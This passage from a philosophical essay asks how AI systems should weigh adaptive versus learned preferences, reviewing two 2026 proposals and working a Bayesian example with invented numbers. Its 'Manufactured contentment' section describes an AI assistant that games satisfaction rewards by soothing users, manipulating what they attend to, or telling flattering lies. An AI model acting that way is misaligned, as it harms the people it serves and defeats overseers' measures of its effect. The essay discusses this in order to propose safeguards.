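Several of the cautious notions treat inaction as neutral, which is a mistake in cases of deprivation. If the AI does nothing, the labourer's preferences will keep developing in a village without a school. Under the "unambiguously desirable" notion, his present dislike of lessons could rule them out even if he would later love to read.

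The mathematics also can't distinguish learning from adaptation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same structure can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose we keep Bob's numbers but replace the conspiracy theories with reading lessons, which the labourer dreads at first and then enjoys. Most of us would now want the AI to go ahead. Since the numbers haven't changed, we would have to justify this by what reading is like and what it does for him.

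### Two proposals from 2026

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence what people want and propose limits on that influence. A system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being under five constraints, two of which give little protection against adaptation. One is that the system should not set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against each other. But a thoroughly adapted person may have no such conflict, and offering her more might create some. The other is that she should endorse the result at the end. But she may do that whatever happened to her, just as the deaf daughter would have been glad of either decision.

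A third constraint limits how far and how fast the system may move her preferences from a baseline. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences encode structural harm, such as discrimination. They allow other baselines, but someone would then have to decide whether to compare the labourer with a man who had no school or with the man he would have been if he had gone to one.

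The remaining two limits are more useful. The system must not make people's factual errors worse, and it may help correct them where the evidence is good. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should preserve or expand that person's options. This favours telling the labourer about the evening class and keeping it open to him. The proposal is only a sketch that doesn't set the size of any limit or explain how to measure a person's preferences well enough to apply the limits.

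In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose starting from a fixed minimum instead. They think an AI should aim to be competent while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and should adapt to local values only where they don't conflict with that minimum. They discuss the use of personal connections to get jobs and public services in several Arab countries. They call local acceptance of this practice a rational adaptation to institutions that serve the powerful, and argue that an AI that helped people use such connections would entrench the system.

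Some of their evidence fits this description poorly. About nine in ten people surveyed in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through connections was common, but people can say this while hating the practice. Someone who asks a cousin for a job may be bargaining, as Narayan's veiled women do. Better evidence is that fewer than half of those surveyed in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable.

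The proposal would also leave many adapted preferences alone. The woman who eats last breaks no law, and she needn't be mistaken about any fact. Kazeev and Phan want to judge competence by results, but the user's goal determines which results count, and her goal is to feed everyone else. Their honesty constraint rules out lying to her for her own good. They warn that an AI rewarded for good outcomes would otherwise learn to lie this way, because flattering illusions can keep people motivated.

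### An invented calculation

None of these proposals includes a way for a system to decide whether a particular preference came from learning or adaptation. The system could decide by weighing the evidence. In an example with invented numbers, a woman who grew up in a village with no road out says she prefers it to the town. The system starts by assuming she is equally likely to have learned what is good about village life or to have adapted to having no alternative.

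A road then opens, and two years later she still prefers the village. Suppose this had a probability of 0.8 if her preference was learned and 0.3 if it was adapted. The probability of learning is now

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

The system next finds that people who moved to the village by choice share her preference. Suppose this had a probability of 0.7 if hers was learned and 0.4 if it was adapted. The second figure is fairly high because people who choose to move somewhere are likely to be people it suits. The probability rises to

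(0.73 × 0.7) ÷ (0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.4) ≈ 0.82.

The result depends heavily on the likelihoods, which nobody has measured for most preferences. If adapted preferences persisted half the time after a new road was built, because moving is expensive and frightening, the same two observations would give a probability of only about 0.74.

The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent once we know how her preference formed, which may not be true. If house prices in the town have doubled, she can't afford to leave and the newcomers can't afford to go back, so both may be making the best of it. Once the system knows that she stayed, the newcomers' contentment might then have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65 instead of 0.7 and 0.4, and their contentment would raise the estimate only from 0.73 to about 0.75. A system that counted a thousand contented villagers as a thousand independent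 observations could become almost certain, even though house prices might explain why all of them are content.

### Mixed cases and the cost of mistakes

An estimate of 0.82 means there is an 82% chance that her preference is wholly learned, not that 82% of it is learned. The estimate relies on the assumption that the preference is either wholly learned or wholly adaptive, which is often false.

We can add a third possibility, that the villager's preference is partly learned and partly adapted. If all three start out equally likely, and the two observations have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 when her preference is mixed, the updated probabilities are about 51% for learned, 38% for mixed and 11% for adapted. If the preference is mixed, the system should ask about each part separately. She may have learned to love her neighbours but merely got used to being hours from a doctor, in which case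 she needs a clinic nearby rather than a new home.

What the system should do also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that her preference is learned, a the cost of leaving her alone if it is adapted, and b the cost of acting if it is learned. Leaving her alone has the lower expected cost when

p > a ÷ (a + b).

Suppose the system could tell her about jobs in the town. If silence would do her 4 units of harm when her preference is adapted, and an unwanted message would do her 1 unit when it is learned, the system should keep quiet only if p is above 0.8. At 0.73 it should tell her, and at 0.82 the decision is close. Suppose instead that a government could push her out by closing the village shop and school. If wrongly uprooting her would do 20 units of harm, it should leave her alone whenever p is above 4 ÷ 24, or about 0.17. The same evidence can therefore justify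 informing her without coming close to justifying pressure. These figures leave out her right to decide for herself, so even a very low p wouldn't by itself justify forcing her to move.

### Manufactured contentment

An AI rewarded for satisfying people can raise its score by improving their lives or by getting them to mind less, and the second is often easier. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging her about her diet, so it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and truly satisfied.

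Such an assistant would also spoil the evidence. If it had spent years making the villager fond of her village, she might have a 0.8 chance of staying after the road opened even if her preference was adapted. That is the same chance as if her preference was not adapted, so her staying would leave the estimate at 0.5. If the newcomers used the same assistant, their contentment might not be evidence either.

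Honesty wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant could tell her only true things and still mention the harvest festival every year but never the bus timetable. Pettigrew trusts preferences that people form by attending closely to something, but that is less reassuring if the assistant decides what she attends to.

One safeguard is to give the assistant to randomly chosen villages and not to others, as Jensen did with the recruiters. If people with the assistant became more content but their health, income and opportunities were no better, we would have reason to suspect the assistant of encouraging adaptation. Developers could also avoid rewarding a system for satisfaction ratings that it can influence.

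An assistant that simply helps is harder to judge. If one reads the labourer's letters aloud whenever he asks, he no longer has to walk four miles to hear them, so he would care even less about learning to read, and with good reason. But he would depend on the assistant for private news and couldn't check what it told him. The assistant could offer to teach him to read from the same letters before treating his indifference as settled.
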